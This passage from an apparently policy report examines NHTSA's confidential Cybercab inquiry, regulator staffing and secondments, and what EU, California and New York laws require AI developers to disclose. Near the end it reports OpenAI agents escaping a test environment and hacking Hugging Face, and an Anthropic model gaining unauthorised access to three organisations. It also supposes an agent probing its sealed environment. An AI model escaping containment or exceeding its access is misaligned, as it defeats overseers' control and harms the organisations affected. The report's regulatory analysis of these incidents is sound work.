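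NHTSA also asked about the brakes, the mirrors, and turn signals that cancel when the steering wheel turns back. Standard 135 provides that "the service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control", and the Cybercab has no visible foot control. NHTSA asked whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls to certify the car. If Tesla did that and then removed them, it may have broken a separate rule against disabling required safety equipment.

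Tesla asked for eight more weeks to respond and got until 30 October. The public version of its response is one sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information" (Rivers, 2026, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*).

So NHTSA has Tesla's answer, which the public can't see. The agency's engineers can compare the answer with the standards and ask follow-up questions. Outsiders can't tell whether Tesla thinks the foot control rule doesn't apply to the Cybercab or believes it has satisfied the rule in some unexpected way, or whether it answered all 21 requests properly.

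NHTSA does not appear to have announced any finding since. 凤凰网's *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉Cybercab合规路径将明确* (2026), a reposted Chinese news item from 3 December, reported no developments after the October deadline, although it also left out Tesla's response. By then Tesla had started a Cybercab service in Dallas and planned another in Miami for 10 December. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, had said that final rules for cars without manual controls would come soon. If those rules come before the audit ends, Tesla may be able to certify new Cybercabs without relying on its current argument, and the public may never learn what that argument was.

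The chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, who signed the special order, also has to rule on Tesla's confidentiality claim. Parts of the claim are probably sound, since the file may well contain test results and engineering drawings. A claim over every word is harder to justify, because Tesla's view of which standards apply is an interpretation of public law, which every other carmaker also has to follow.

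A rival might find that interpretation valuable. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, also certified a vehicle without manual controls and was investigated, according to the Associated Press (Condon, 2026, *Federal regulators are investigating Musk’s new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs a day after launch*). Zoox later applied for an exemption and received it on 30 July 2026. NHTSA granted it on condition that Zoox keeps reporting data, according to the law firm Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*. Zoox would presumably like to know whether it could have avoided the exemption process and this condition. But if Tesla has found a lawful way to avoid that process, its competitors should be able to use it too. If Tesla's argument is wrong, they are the people most likely to explain why.

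The Environmental Protection Agency has posted Tesla's application for the Cybercab's emissions certificate, in which Suraj Nagaraj, a senior director at Tesla, listed a lithium-ion battery and a single motor. These details reveal little, but they show that Tesla can describe some of the car's design in public when it needs an agency's approval.

Tesla had left even less of a public record a year earlier. In July 2025 NHTSA's defects office asked Tesla about its new robotaxi service in Austin, including the fleet's size, and Tesla replied in meetings. NHTSA said Tesla had requested confidential treatment and that no public version of the response existed, according to Bloomberg Law's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025).

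### Reasons for secrecy

Protecting trade secrets is a better reason to withhold methods, data and code than to withhold information about failures. Tesla correctly complains that rivals could learn how it investigates incidents, but that knowledge might make the rivals' cars safer.

Security is a good reason to withhold a narrower set of facts. An attacker could use an exact description of how a driverless car checks that an instruction comes from the company's staff, but would gain little from knowing that the car has separate perception and planning networks.

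Officials also want companies to be candid. An engineer may admit in private that the team does not understand a failure, but may not put this in writing if a plaintiff's lawyer will read it the next week. This argument for confidentiality is strongest for information that companies volunteer, such as early warnings and informal explanations. It is weaker for answers to a special order, which companies have to give anyway. But a company can answer an order grudgingly, and NHTSA would learn less if lawyers wrote every reply to disclose as little as possible.

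### What secrecy costs

The main drawback of confidentiality is that outsiders cannot correct mistakes. Barr could challenge NASA's assumptions about the Camry's memory only because a lawsuit gave him the source code. In *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record* (2026), Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, described another case to US senators. After a 2019 crash in which a Tesla using driver assistance killed one person and seriously injured another, Tesla insisted for years that it did not have key data. An independent computer expert then recovered the data from a module in the car, and Tesla acknowledged that it also had the data on its servers.

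Smith also showed that outsiders can criticise a design in detail when the company has published an account of it. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals, and Waymo's cars added to the gridlock because its remote staff could not keep up with their requests for help. Waymo explained publicly that it had designed for individual signals failing but not for many failing at once. Smith gave the company credit for the explanation, then pointed out that the outage had affected only part of one city, and that a large earthquake or a regional failure of the phone network would be far worse. A federal advisory committee had warned of the problem a year earlier.

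When companies don't publish, advisers and other regulators keep using whatever descriptions are public. NHTSA may have learned a good deal about Waymo's system from the answers to its May 2024 letter, but those answers were sealed, so Cummings and other outside experts still had only research papers to go on when they advised legislators, journalists or state agencies.

Given these drawbacks, there is a good case for keeping particular facts secret but a poor one for withholding whole answers. But someone has to go through each answer and separate the facts that need protection from the rest. A company has no reason to keep the protected portion small, and the chief counsel's office has many other duties.

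### Constitutional limits in the United States

Companies can also challenge laws that require publication as unconstitutional. In December 2025, Musk's company xAI sued California over a law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. xAI argued that the state was taking its trade secrets without compensation and forcing it to speak.

In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He accepted that details of training data could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had not shown that its datasets, or its methods of preparing them, were unusual. The ruling was preliminary and depended on how little xAI had said about its own data, so a developer with a more specific complaint might do better.

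The argument about compensation goes back to *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a dispute over safety data that pesticide makers had to submit to the government. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, so the government might owe Monsanto compensation for disclosing data the company had submitted under a legal guarantee of confidentiality. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted knowing that the government could disclose them. A regulator is therefore less likely to owe compensation if it announces its publication rules before it collects anything, as NHTSA did with crash reports.

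The First Amendment limits what the government can make a company say. Courts have allowed rules that require "purely factual and uncontroversial" statements about a product much more readily than rules that require opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for the western states blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. A few weeks earlier, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court had blocked a requirement that companies assess and report the risk that their online services would expose children to harmful material. The court found a First Amendment problem even though those reports would have gone to the state in confidence.

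So a regulator cannot assume that a disclosure duty is safe from legal challenge even if the public never sees the result. But both cases involved judgements about other people's speech, not questions about a particular product under investigation, such as those NHTSA put to Tesla. An AI regulator could probably defend asking which software version was running or what a test score was. It would have more difficulty defending an order that a company explain in writing how its product might harm society, which is closer to what some AI laws require.

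The federal government has sided with the companies in this argument. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws, including any that force developers to disclose information in ways that would violate the First Amendment.

### Confidentiality under the EU AI Act

Article 78, which contains the main confidentiality rules of the EU's AI Act, requires the Commission, national authorities and others who help apply the Act to protect the trade secrets they receive, including source code. Authorities may request only the data strictly necessary to assess risks and exercise their powers. They must have adequate cybersecurity and delete the data once they no longer need it for the original purpose.

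These rules give a company better reasons to hand over sensitive material, but the deletion rule can leave later investigators without records they need. An official investigating a failure in 2029 may want to know how the design looked in 2027, and a colleague may already have properly deleted the file.

The Act is more explicit than Part 512 about sharing with other regulators. The Commission and member states may exchange confidential information with authorities outside the EU with which they have a suitable confidentiality arrangement. The public sees much less. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, but they give the fuller technical documentation to the authorities on request.

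### Between a sealed file and full publication

One compromise is to show the material to outside experts who agree to keep it secret. NHTSA can already do this with contractors, and the EU has a scientific panel of independent experts with a duty of confidentiality. A good expert with the real documents can find errors that public material would not reveal. But if they discover that a widely used description of a driving system is wrong, their confidentiality agreement may prevent them from telling the people who are using it. This works much better if the expert may publish conclusions, as NASA did on Toyota, while the code and test data stay private.

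Redacted versions reach more people, but their value depends on who does the redacting. The Cybercab file has a redacted version, but Tesla published only a single sentence. California's 2025 law on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) lets developers redact their published safety documents to protect trade secrets or security. Usefully, it also requires them to describe the nature of what they removed and their reasons, as far as those concerns allow, and to keep the full text for five years. A similar rule at NHTSA would have made it awkward for Tesla to publish so little.

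Regulators can also delay publication. Under Part 512, NHTSA presumes that plans for a future model are confidential only until the model goes on sale, and the chief counsel can lift protection because time has passed. Permanent secrecy, which Tesla requested in the crash report audit, is hard to defend for software that the company may replace within a year or two. Publishing after two or three years would avoid much of the commercial harm and still help people who study old crashes. But it would do little for an adviser who needs to know how the cars work now, and it might lead people to trust an outdated description.

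For the Cybercab, NHTSA could publish Tesla's list of inapplicable standards and its legal reasons now, let outside engineers examine the test data under a confidentiality agreement, and keep the drawings sealed. Part 512 allows the chief counsel to reject part of a confidentiality claim, and a FOIA request would set a deadline for the decision.

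## Do regulators have people who can understand the answers, and can secondments supply them?

Since Tesla marked its entire Cybercab answer confidential, hardly anyone outside NHTSA can check it. The agency's staff need to know vehicle law and enough about driving software to notice when an answer is true but doesn't address the question. NHTSA had few such people at the start of 2025 and soon lost some of them.

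### Staff at NHTSA

Under President Biden, NHTSA grew from about 600 employees to about 800. It used some of the growth to form a team of about seven people to oversee automated vehicles, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk's DOGE reportedly cuts staff at agency that regulates Elon Musk's Tesla*.

In February 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, set out to dismiss probationary employees across the government, who are new to their jobs and easier to dismiss than others. NHTSA laid off 4% of its staff, a spokesperson said in Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Laid Off 4% of Staff, Spokesperson Says* (2025). But its automation team lost three of its seven members, according to Planetizen's *NHTSA Cuts Could Make Roads More Dangerous* (2025), which summarised Washington Post reporting. One of the dismissed engineers said that very few people in the federal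 government had understood the technology adequately, and that the number was now "almost nonexistent".

Musk's role made the cuts look suspicious. Fortune (2025) pointed out that his team was removing jobs at an agency that had investigated deadly crashes involving Tesla's cars, and that he had accused the agency of holding back self-driving technology. But a rule of firing new employees would also have removed several members of the automation team, because they had only recently joined the government.

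A much larger loss followed when the Trump administration offered federal employees money to leave. Burnett's *NHTSA to shed over 25% of workforce under new Trump rules* reported that NHTSA was shrinking from 772 people to 555. Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, said his department had not cut any safety-critical employees, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Shedding More Than 25% of Employees* (2025). At the time, NHTSA had 73 open defect investigations that began before the change of president, eight of them into Tesla (Insurance Journal, 2025).

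NHTSA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027* gives a more detailed account. It counts staff in full-time equivalents (one is a year of full-time work). US fiscal years end in September.

| What the staff work on | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 (requested) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicle safety | 484 | 390 | 368 |
| Driver behaviour and crash data | 217 | 146 | 120 |
| Grants to states | 81 | 54 | 56 |
| Total | 782 | 590 | 544 |

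The number of vehicle safety staff, who write the standards and investigate defects, fell by 19% between 2025 and 2026. The other two groups each shrank by about a third, so NHTSA protected the vehicle safety staff to some extent. Most of the further drop in 2027 comes from the Transportation Department moving 59 full-time equivalents of support work, such as computing and procurement, to the secretary's office.

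NHTSA seems to be rehiring. It added 13 full-time equivalents to its 2027 figures to account for a full year's work by new staff from 2026. It also budgeted for 603 positions in 2026, 48 more than the 555 people it expected to remain after the 2025 departures, though the two counts may not be strictly comparable. The budget has no breakdown by office, so it doesn't show how many people work in the defects office or whether any of the new staff know driving software.

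Senator Maria Cantwell said at a hearing in early 2026 that the automation office had at one point been down to four people, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Warns Trump Administration Gutting of NHTSA Puts Americans at Risk*. She added, according to the committee's transcript, "I don't even know if they knew about automation". Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, told the same hearing that the office "could fit in the McDonald's".

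In July 2025, Senator Gary Peters asked Jonathan Morrison about reports that NHTSA's automation office had lost more than half its staff, according to a transcript on Dailymotion. Morrison, who became NHTSA's administrator that September, replied that he had seen the reports but was not yet at the agency. He told senators he was committed to hiring.

### Delays and missing skills

Auditors had found NHTSA short of skills long before these cuts. In 2015, after General Motors recalled cars with faulty ignition switches, the Transportation Department's inspector general criticised the defects office for weak data analysis and for the size and training of its staff (Work Truck's *DOT Audit Criticizes Federal Safety Investigations* (2015)). The inspector general's office later audited a sample of 35 defect investigations from 2018 to 2021. NHTSA aimed to finish a preliminary investigation within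 120 days and the full engineering analysis within a year, but it missed its deadlines in 33 of the 35, according to Motor1.

NHTSA still takes longer than that. It opened its preliminary investigation of Waymo's driving around school buses in October 2025 and closed it in November 2026 to start another one. Some of the delay came from waiting for Waymo's answers and then for its recall to take effect, but a company may replace its software several times during an investigation that long.

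The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed skills across the Transportation Department. The department had identified most of the skills it needed to oversee automated vehicles, and it surveyed staff about some of them in 2016 and 2020. But it had not surveyed staff in data analysis or cybersecurity jobs, according to FreightWaves' *DOT may not be ready to take on automation safety*. An official who has to check Tesla's explanation of its late crash reports needs both skills, and the department didn't know how much of either it had.

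The effect of the 2025 cuts is harder to measure. Cantwell said that NHTSA opened 41% fewer recall investigations in 2025 than in 2024, and blamed the loss of staff. The loss of staff may be the reason, but the new administration also wanted lighter regulation, and one year's fall isn't enough evidence to separate the two causes. An inspector general's audit might have settled the question, but DOT OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) lists 22 audits for the six months to March 2026, none of NHTSA.

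NHTSA has researchers who work on this technology. In November 2025 one of them gave a conference talk on AI and functional safety, the engineering of systems so that faults don't cause harm. But NHTSA (2026) wrote in a report to Congress that it was still finalising its "introductory research" into the AI techniques in driving systems. It divided a driving system into perception, path planning and control, much as it had in 2020, and described research to evaluate these parts separately and together. By then Waymo had published its account of a system in which perception and path planning overlap.

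### Pay, and the AI institutes

Low pay is the usual explanation for these gaps. Most federal engineers are paid on the General Schedule, a salary scale that topped out at $195,200 a year in 2025. Senior machine-learning engineers at robotaxi companies and AI laboratories often earn more than that in salary alone, and they may also get shares.

Pay can't be the whole explanation. NHTSA recruited an automation team on government salaries, and then the government fired three of its members. Some engineers accept lower pay for job security or the chance to do public service, and the firings made the promise of security much less believable. Raising salaries would probably help NHTSA less now than in 2024.

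Other governments have built larger teams for general-purpose AI. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. The EU AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, had more than 125 staff that year, but this total includes lawyers, economists and administrators.

The British institute has many technical people, but neither Britain nor the United States has gone as far as requiring companies to use the evaluation tools that such bodies develop (Hadfield and Clark, 2026, *Regulatory Markets*). NHTSA, by contrast, can order a company to answer under oath but has few people to read the answer.

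The British institute is also unusual. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) used public information up to August 2026 to compare how well 24 countries were prepared for the risks of advanced AI. Most did better on having institutions than on technical evaluation and verifying companies' claims. A government can set up an office in a few months, but staffing it with people who can test a model takes longer.

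Both the British and American institutes have recruited from AI laboratories. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind. In April 2024 the US Commerce Department named Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as head of AI safety at its AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Christiano had also founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team became METR, a non-profit that AI developers hire to test their models. As his career shows, the field is small, so an official like him will often have to judge the work of former colleagues, even if he has sold all his shares and cut all formal ties.

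### How a secondment works

Irving and Christiano changed employers, whereas a secondee keeps their job and later returns to it. Secondment avoids much of the pay problem because the home employer can keep paying the salary.

In the United States, the main legal route for secondments is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. It lets a federal agency borrow people from universities, state and local governments and some non-profit organisations. A posting can last up to two years, and the agency can extend it by up to two more. The agency and the home employer negotiate whether the agency pays all, part or none of the salary.

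Most of the ethics laws for permanent staff also apply to borrowed staff while they are at the agency. One makes it a crime for an official to take part in a matter that affects their own finances or those of their employer, and the university that lent them counts as an employer. Another makes it a crime to reveal trade secrets they learn on the job. A professor on loan to NHTSA could therefore analyse crash reports from every carmaker, but couldn't help decide whether her own university gets a research contract, or share Tesla's confidential answers with her laboratory.

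For-profit companies can't lend staff under this Act, so NHTSA can't use it to borrow an engineer from Waymo. It could appoint one as a "special government employee", who works up to 130 days a year and may keep a private job. But the same conflict-of-interest law would bar that engineer from decisions about Waymo. Waymo's rivals would also have good reason to object if the engineer could read their confidential files.

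The European Commission borrows "seconded national experts", most of them civil servants from member states. Their home employers keep paying them, and the Commission usually adds an allowance. Other governments are more willing to borrow from companies. The British civil service brings in finance professionals from the private sector, and Singapore both sends civil servants to companies and takes people from them, according to von Knebel. Canada plans to bring 50 outside leaders from technology, finance, science and other fields into its public service. That target counts arrivals, so a department could meet it without learning anything.

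### Cummings at NHTSA

Missy Cummings's time as NHTSA's safety adviser shows the benefits and difficulties of bringing an outside expert into an agency. She had spent 20 years designing and testing unmanned systems. She joined from Duke University in late 2021 and stayed until 2023, then returned to academia at George Mason University.

Tesla's supporters objected to her appointment because she had criticised the company and had sat on the board of Veoneer, which supplied sensors and driver assistance technology to carmakers. Musk called her biased. A board seat gives someone a financial reason to favour one company over another, and the usual remedy is to give it up. Published criticism of a product is much weaker evidence of a conflict. An agency that excluded everyone who had criticised Tesla's software would be left with people who approved of it or had never studied it.

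Cummings reportedly recused herself from matters involving Tesla. This made it harder to attack NHTSA's decisions as biased, but it also kept the agency's best-known expert on automation away from the company with the most widely used driver assistance software in the country. NHTSA had very few other people who could take her place on those matters.

She could still work on data from the whole industry. In George Mason University's *From ChatGPT to Tesla's Autopilot*, she said that she had analysed all of NHTSA's crash data herself. She found that people in crashes were more likely to suffer serious injury or death if the car had a "convenience" feature, one that steers and controls speed for the driver. This doesn't prove that the features make crashes worse, because drivers often use them on fast roads and carmakers are more likely to hear about severe crashes than minor ones. NHTSA got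 this analysis because it had the data and, for a while, someone who wanted to analyse them.

After she left, Cummings argued in IEEE Spectrum that federal and state transport departments have too few people who understand the technology deeply. She thought the Department of Defense, Homeland Security and other bodies had the same problem, and that it predated any one administration. Without such people, she wrote, industry greatly influences the discussion, and so do "Chicken Littles" who think machines have already outsmarted humans.

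She proposed better pay and bonuses, rewards for professors who serve in government, AI courses for officials at every level, scholarships for students who agree to work for the government for a few years, and placements for agency staff in university laboratories. She wrote that recruiting such people "can be easily done", which looks too optimistic after the dismissals of 2025, when a scholarship student who had joined NHTSA in 2024 would have been among the easiest people to fire.

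### Whether borrowed experts favour their employer

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. Bribes are the crudest means, and the hope of a well-paid industry job later is a subtler one. Von Knebel also describes "cultural capture", in which officials identify with people in the industry, defer to its most impressive members or feel loyal to friends there.

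Cultural capture is the bigger worry with seconded engineers because it can happen without bad faith. An engineer from Waymo may sincerely believe that every driverless car should have a separate layer to check its plans, while one from Wayve may believe that such layers make a car brittle. Either could write a safety standard that happens to suit their old employer while believing it only describes good engineering.

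The research that von Knebel cites is mixed. In some studies, companies preferred to hire regulators who had been tougher than average, perhaps because toughness signals competence. An official who wants an industry job would then have a reason to learn the subject well and enforce the rules. But other evidence suggests that commissioners who later worked in industry became more supportive of it during their last year in office. Both findings concern officials who left for industry, not engineers on loan from it, so they are only a rough guide to secondments.

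Von Knebel recommends that regulatory staff wait at least two years before working for a company they oversaw. This would remove the temptation to favor a company in return for an immediate job there. It would also make the work less attractive to the people agencies most need, who would be giving up a high salary now and their best job offers later.

A cooling-off rule also can't be combined with a secondment from a regulated company, because it would forbid the secondee from returning to that company as planned. A government must either exempt secondees, which leaves the temptation in place, or borrow staff only from organisations it doesn't regulate.

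Regulators can instead borrow experts from universities or from other government bodies, as NHTSA did when it brought in NASA engineers to study Toyota's throttles. But academics often receive research funding from industry, and they tend to know published designs better than commercial ones.

Another way to reduce bias is to recruit from several competing companies. A former Wayve engineer would be quick to question a standard that favoured Waymo's design, and vice versa. This takes more than four people, which is one reason von Knebel's finding that shortages make capture worse seems right. An agency with only one expert has to trust that person's judgement because no other expert there can challenge it.

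Non-disclosure agreements can also limit what people from industry contribute, as Morrison's case shows. He was NHTSA's chief counsel during Trump's first term and then spent four years at Apple, in the group that was reportedly developing a self-driving car. When senators asked him to describe this work, he replied that non-disclosure agreements prevented him. He had not asked Apple to waive them, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic Questions for the Record* (2025). He promised to consult NHTSA's ethics official before dealing with anything that could affect Apple.

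Apple had largely given up on its car by then, so the conflict of interest was probably small. But the agreements would also apply to someone from a company that runs thousands of robotaxis. Recruits can use their general skills in a new job, but they usually can't tell a regulator about the secret design of a former employer's product, so NHTSA would still have to ask Waymo how its validation layer works.

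### Whether their knowledge lasts

Even the general knowledge goes out of date. An engineer who left Waymo for NHTSA at the start of 2024 would have missed the August 2025 software change that made the cars pass school buses, and any redesign that led to the system Waymo described that December. The engineer's knowledge of the car would have been almost two years old by the time NHTSA wrote its school bus questions.

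They would still have been useful, because knowing how to investigate a driving system stays useful longer than knowing how one is built. Someone who has debugged such systems might have persuaded NHTSA to use its December 2025 letters to order replay experiments, such as the one with the altered traffic light. That person might also have warned the agency which answers could look informative without explaining what the car did.

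Short secondments keep an agency's knowledge more current, because each new secondee has just come from a working laboratory. But secondees need time to learn how a government agency works, and one who leaves after a year may take most of what they know with them. Von Knebel warns that an agency that relies on borrowed expertise and never trains its own people can become more dependent on outsiders than before.

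As a remedy, he proposes that secondments have explicit goals for passing on knowledge, and that agencies train their regular staff and set up groups in which specialists from different regulators share what they have learned. He also wants governments to assess each scheme before it starts and review it afterwards to find out who took part, what influence they had and whether the public benefited. Such reviews would be valuable because there is little other evidence on whether secondments work.

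An agency can also preserve some expertise in its documents. NHTSA could reuse its May 2024 questions to Waymo in December 2025 even if the people who came up with them had left. But someone has to understand the questions to keep them up to date.

The best protection is a permanent technical team, and von Knebel recommends the British institute as a model. Permanent staff can teach each secondee how the agency works and remember what the last one found out. They can also judge when a secondee is wrong or biased, which a department with no engineers can't do. If NHTSA could afford only one, it would do better to hire a dozen permanent engineers than to bring in a series of secondees.

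Permanent staff can be lost too. NHTSA's automation team was meant to last, but it lost three members within weeks of a change of president. Secondees paid by their universities would have been harder to cut for budget reasons, although an agency can also end a secondment early. Regulators therefore have reason to use both permanent staff and secondees. Von Knebel similarly argues for spreading the risk across several ways of learning from industry.

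The other methods he considers also have weaknesses. In a regulatory sandbox, companies try out products under supervision and with relaxed rules. Officials learn a lot, but one sandbox can cost six figures or more, and companies that take part may get special treatment. Advisory panels are cheap and quick to set up, but industry can dominate them. Only four of the 52 members of the EU's expert group on AI ethics were ethicists, and the group removed its proposed "red lines" on autonomous weapons and surveillance of citizens.

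### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, who works at the AI company Anthropic, think that governments will never employ enough good engineers and that hiring more wouldn't solve the problem. They argue that government engineers lack the incentives and support to invent new ways of overseeing AI, and that this work needs private investment closer in scale to what companies spend on AI itself.

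Their alternative is a "regulatory market". A government decides what results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for driverless cars. It licenses several private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits, and each carmaker has to choose and pay one. The private regulator works out the technical requirements, monitors the carmaker and can impose penalties. The government audits the private regulators and can suspend or revoke the licence of any that doesn't deliver the results.

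A private regulator of driverless cars might, for example, require access to a fleet's data and use machine learning to spot risky driving before it causes a crash. It could pay salaries closer to the industry's, since the carmakers would be funding it. Engineers who had built driving systems could start such firms and bring their knowledge with them. One private regulator could also work in many countries, with a licence from each, so a small country could benefit from expertise it couldn't afford to build.

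A carmaker might pick the most lenient regulator. To prevent this, Hadfield and Clark argue that private regulators should compete on cost and efficiency but not on strictness, because the government sets the results that all of them must achieve. Private regulators would also have a reason to report a competitor that was cheating, and officials could watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies.

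This answer depends on whether the government can measure the results. It can measure common events, such as minor collisions, reasonably well. Deaths are rare enough that a small fleet could drive for years before anyone could tell from its record whether it was safe. Hadfield and Clark's other main example is preventing people from using AI models to make biological weapons, where a government can't wait for the results. They suggest that a group of experts judge whether a private regulator's tests justify "high confidence" that a model is safe from such misuse. That group would need the same scarce experts whom governments struggle to hire.

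Hadfield and Clark accept that their system would fail if governments didn't pay for oversight, as earlier systems have. Before the financial crisis of 2008, credit rating agencies judged investments for the public with no formal government oversight, and they were badly wrong. In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration had too little money to supervise Boeing's certification of its own aircraft properly, and government inspectors had warned of this repeatedly before the 737 MAX crashes. Hadfield and Clark also concede that a market for regulators needs enough customers. If only two or three companies make a product, several regulators can't compete for their business, and losing one customer by being too strict could ruin a regulator.

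American robotaxis come close to that case. Waymo provides most of the driverless rides, so a private regulator that lost Waymo as a customer would have little business left. A regulatory market might work better for the many companies that use AI in hiring or lending, where no single customer matters as much.

Clark's position at Anthropic is a reason for some caution, since the company would be among those choosing and paying a regulator. But the proposal would also subject Anthropic to compulsory outside testing, so it isn't simply a plan to escape oversight. The government would still need its own engineers, as the proposal acknowledges. Somebody at NHTSA would have to decide what accident rate to demand, check the private regulators' figures and judge their monitoring methods.

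## What must developers of general-purpose AI tell regulators about their models?

NHTSA learns the most about a driving system by asking questions after something goes wrong, so it needs staff who know what to ask. For general-purpose AI models, several governments have passed laws that specify what information developers must prepare in advance. Developers must then publish it, send it to an agency, or keep it ready in case officials ask.

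Developers must disclose very different things in different jurisdictions. The European Union requires them to describe how they built a model. California and New York mostly require them to explain how they manage a model's dangers, and a company could comply with either state's frontier AI law without saying what kind of network it had trained. China keeps a registry of algorithms that includes some design information, though its officials care mainly about what the models produce for the public.

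### The European file

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to keep a file of technical documentation up to date. Annex XI lists the contents, which include:

- the model's architecture and its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets;
- the training method, the main design choices with the reasons and assumptions behind them, and what the developer trained the model to optimise for;
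- the type and origin of the training data, how the developer obtained and filtered them, and how many data points there were;
- the training compute and the training time;
- the known or estimated energy consumption.

Some models fall into a legal category called "systemic risk", which is meant for the most capable ones. Their developers must also provide test results, a description of any adversarial testing (in which people try to make the model misbehave) and, where relevant, an account of how the software components fit together.

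This is close to what a regulator would want to know about a design, but the developer keeps the file until the AI Office or a national authority asks for it. Companies that build products on the model get a shorter version. The public gets only a summary of the training data. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it is publishing this summary. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Developers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply, when many of those models will be out of use.

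The Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, contains a Model Documentation Form for this information. The form is less demanding than Annex XI sounds. The recommended length for the description of the architecture is 20 words, and the example given is "a transformer architecture". Nearly all leading language models use the transformer network design, so this answer would tell an official very little about a particular model. The other recommended lengths are 100 words on the model's design, 400 on the training process and 200 on the reasons for the main choices. In December 2025, Waymo gave the general public more detail than that about its cars.

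Article 91 lets the Commission go beyond the form and demand the full documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. A developer can be fined for refusing a request or giving a misleading answer. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, put the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, more than four times the most that NHTSA can fine a carmaker for a related series of violations.

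The Code also requires signatories to send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report when they put a systemic-risk model on the market. The report outlines the architecture, training method and data, explains how the model differs from the developer's earlier ones, and gives the results of safety evaluations. Officials therefore receive at least some design information about the most capable models on sale without having to ask for it.

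### What the EU has asked for so far

The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers in the EU, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that he had found the supervision very cooperative until then, but that the AI Office now expected developers to have their documents ready. He added that developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions.

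That summer, OpenAI agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests.

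Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The Commission later asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how they had changed their safety practices in response. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

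In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January (summarised in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

None of the questions that have become public is about architecture or parameter counts. That is reasonable for these incidents, because an investigator who wants to find out why an agent escaped from a test needs to know what the agent had permission to do and how the engineers had sealed off the test computers. The number of parameters would hardly help. But outsiders can't tell whether the AI Office has yet used an Annex XI file to check anything.

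### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026 to developers that have trained a model with more than a set amount of compute. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties.

A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that lists the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, and its intended uses. The report also summarises the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks and describes the role of any outside evaluators. The developer sends incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

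The developer doesn't have to mention the architecture, the number of parameters, the training method or the energy consumption in any of these documents. Another California law, AB 2013, requires a public summary of the training data, which must state whether the datasets contain copyrighted or personal material. xAI has challenged this law in court.

New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, and its requirements are due to take effect in January 2027. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes its provisions on internal use as nearly identical to California's. The two laws differ more on incident reporting. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and California gives them 15 days, but both require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Unlike RAISE, California's law also protects whistleblowers.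 It requires large developers to give staff who work on critical safety risks an anonymous way to report concerns, and to update them every month on the company's response.

Incident reports may be where a developer reveals the most about its design, as Waymo did in its school bus recall. But *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of SB 53 and the EU Act that found no duty to report near misses and no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report. If an engineer notices a test agent probing the edge of its sealed environment and shuts it down in time, the regulator may never hear about a weakness that another agent could exploit later.

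### China's registry

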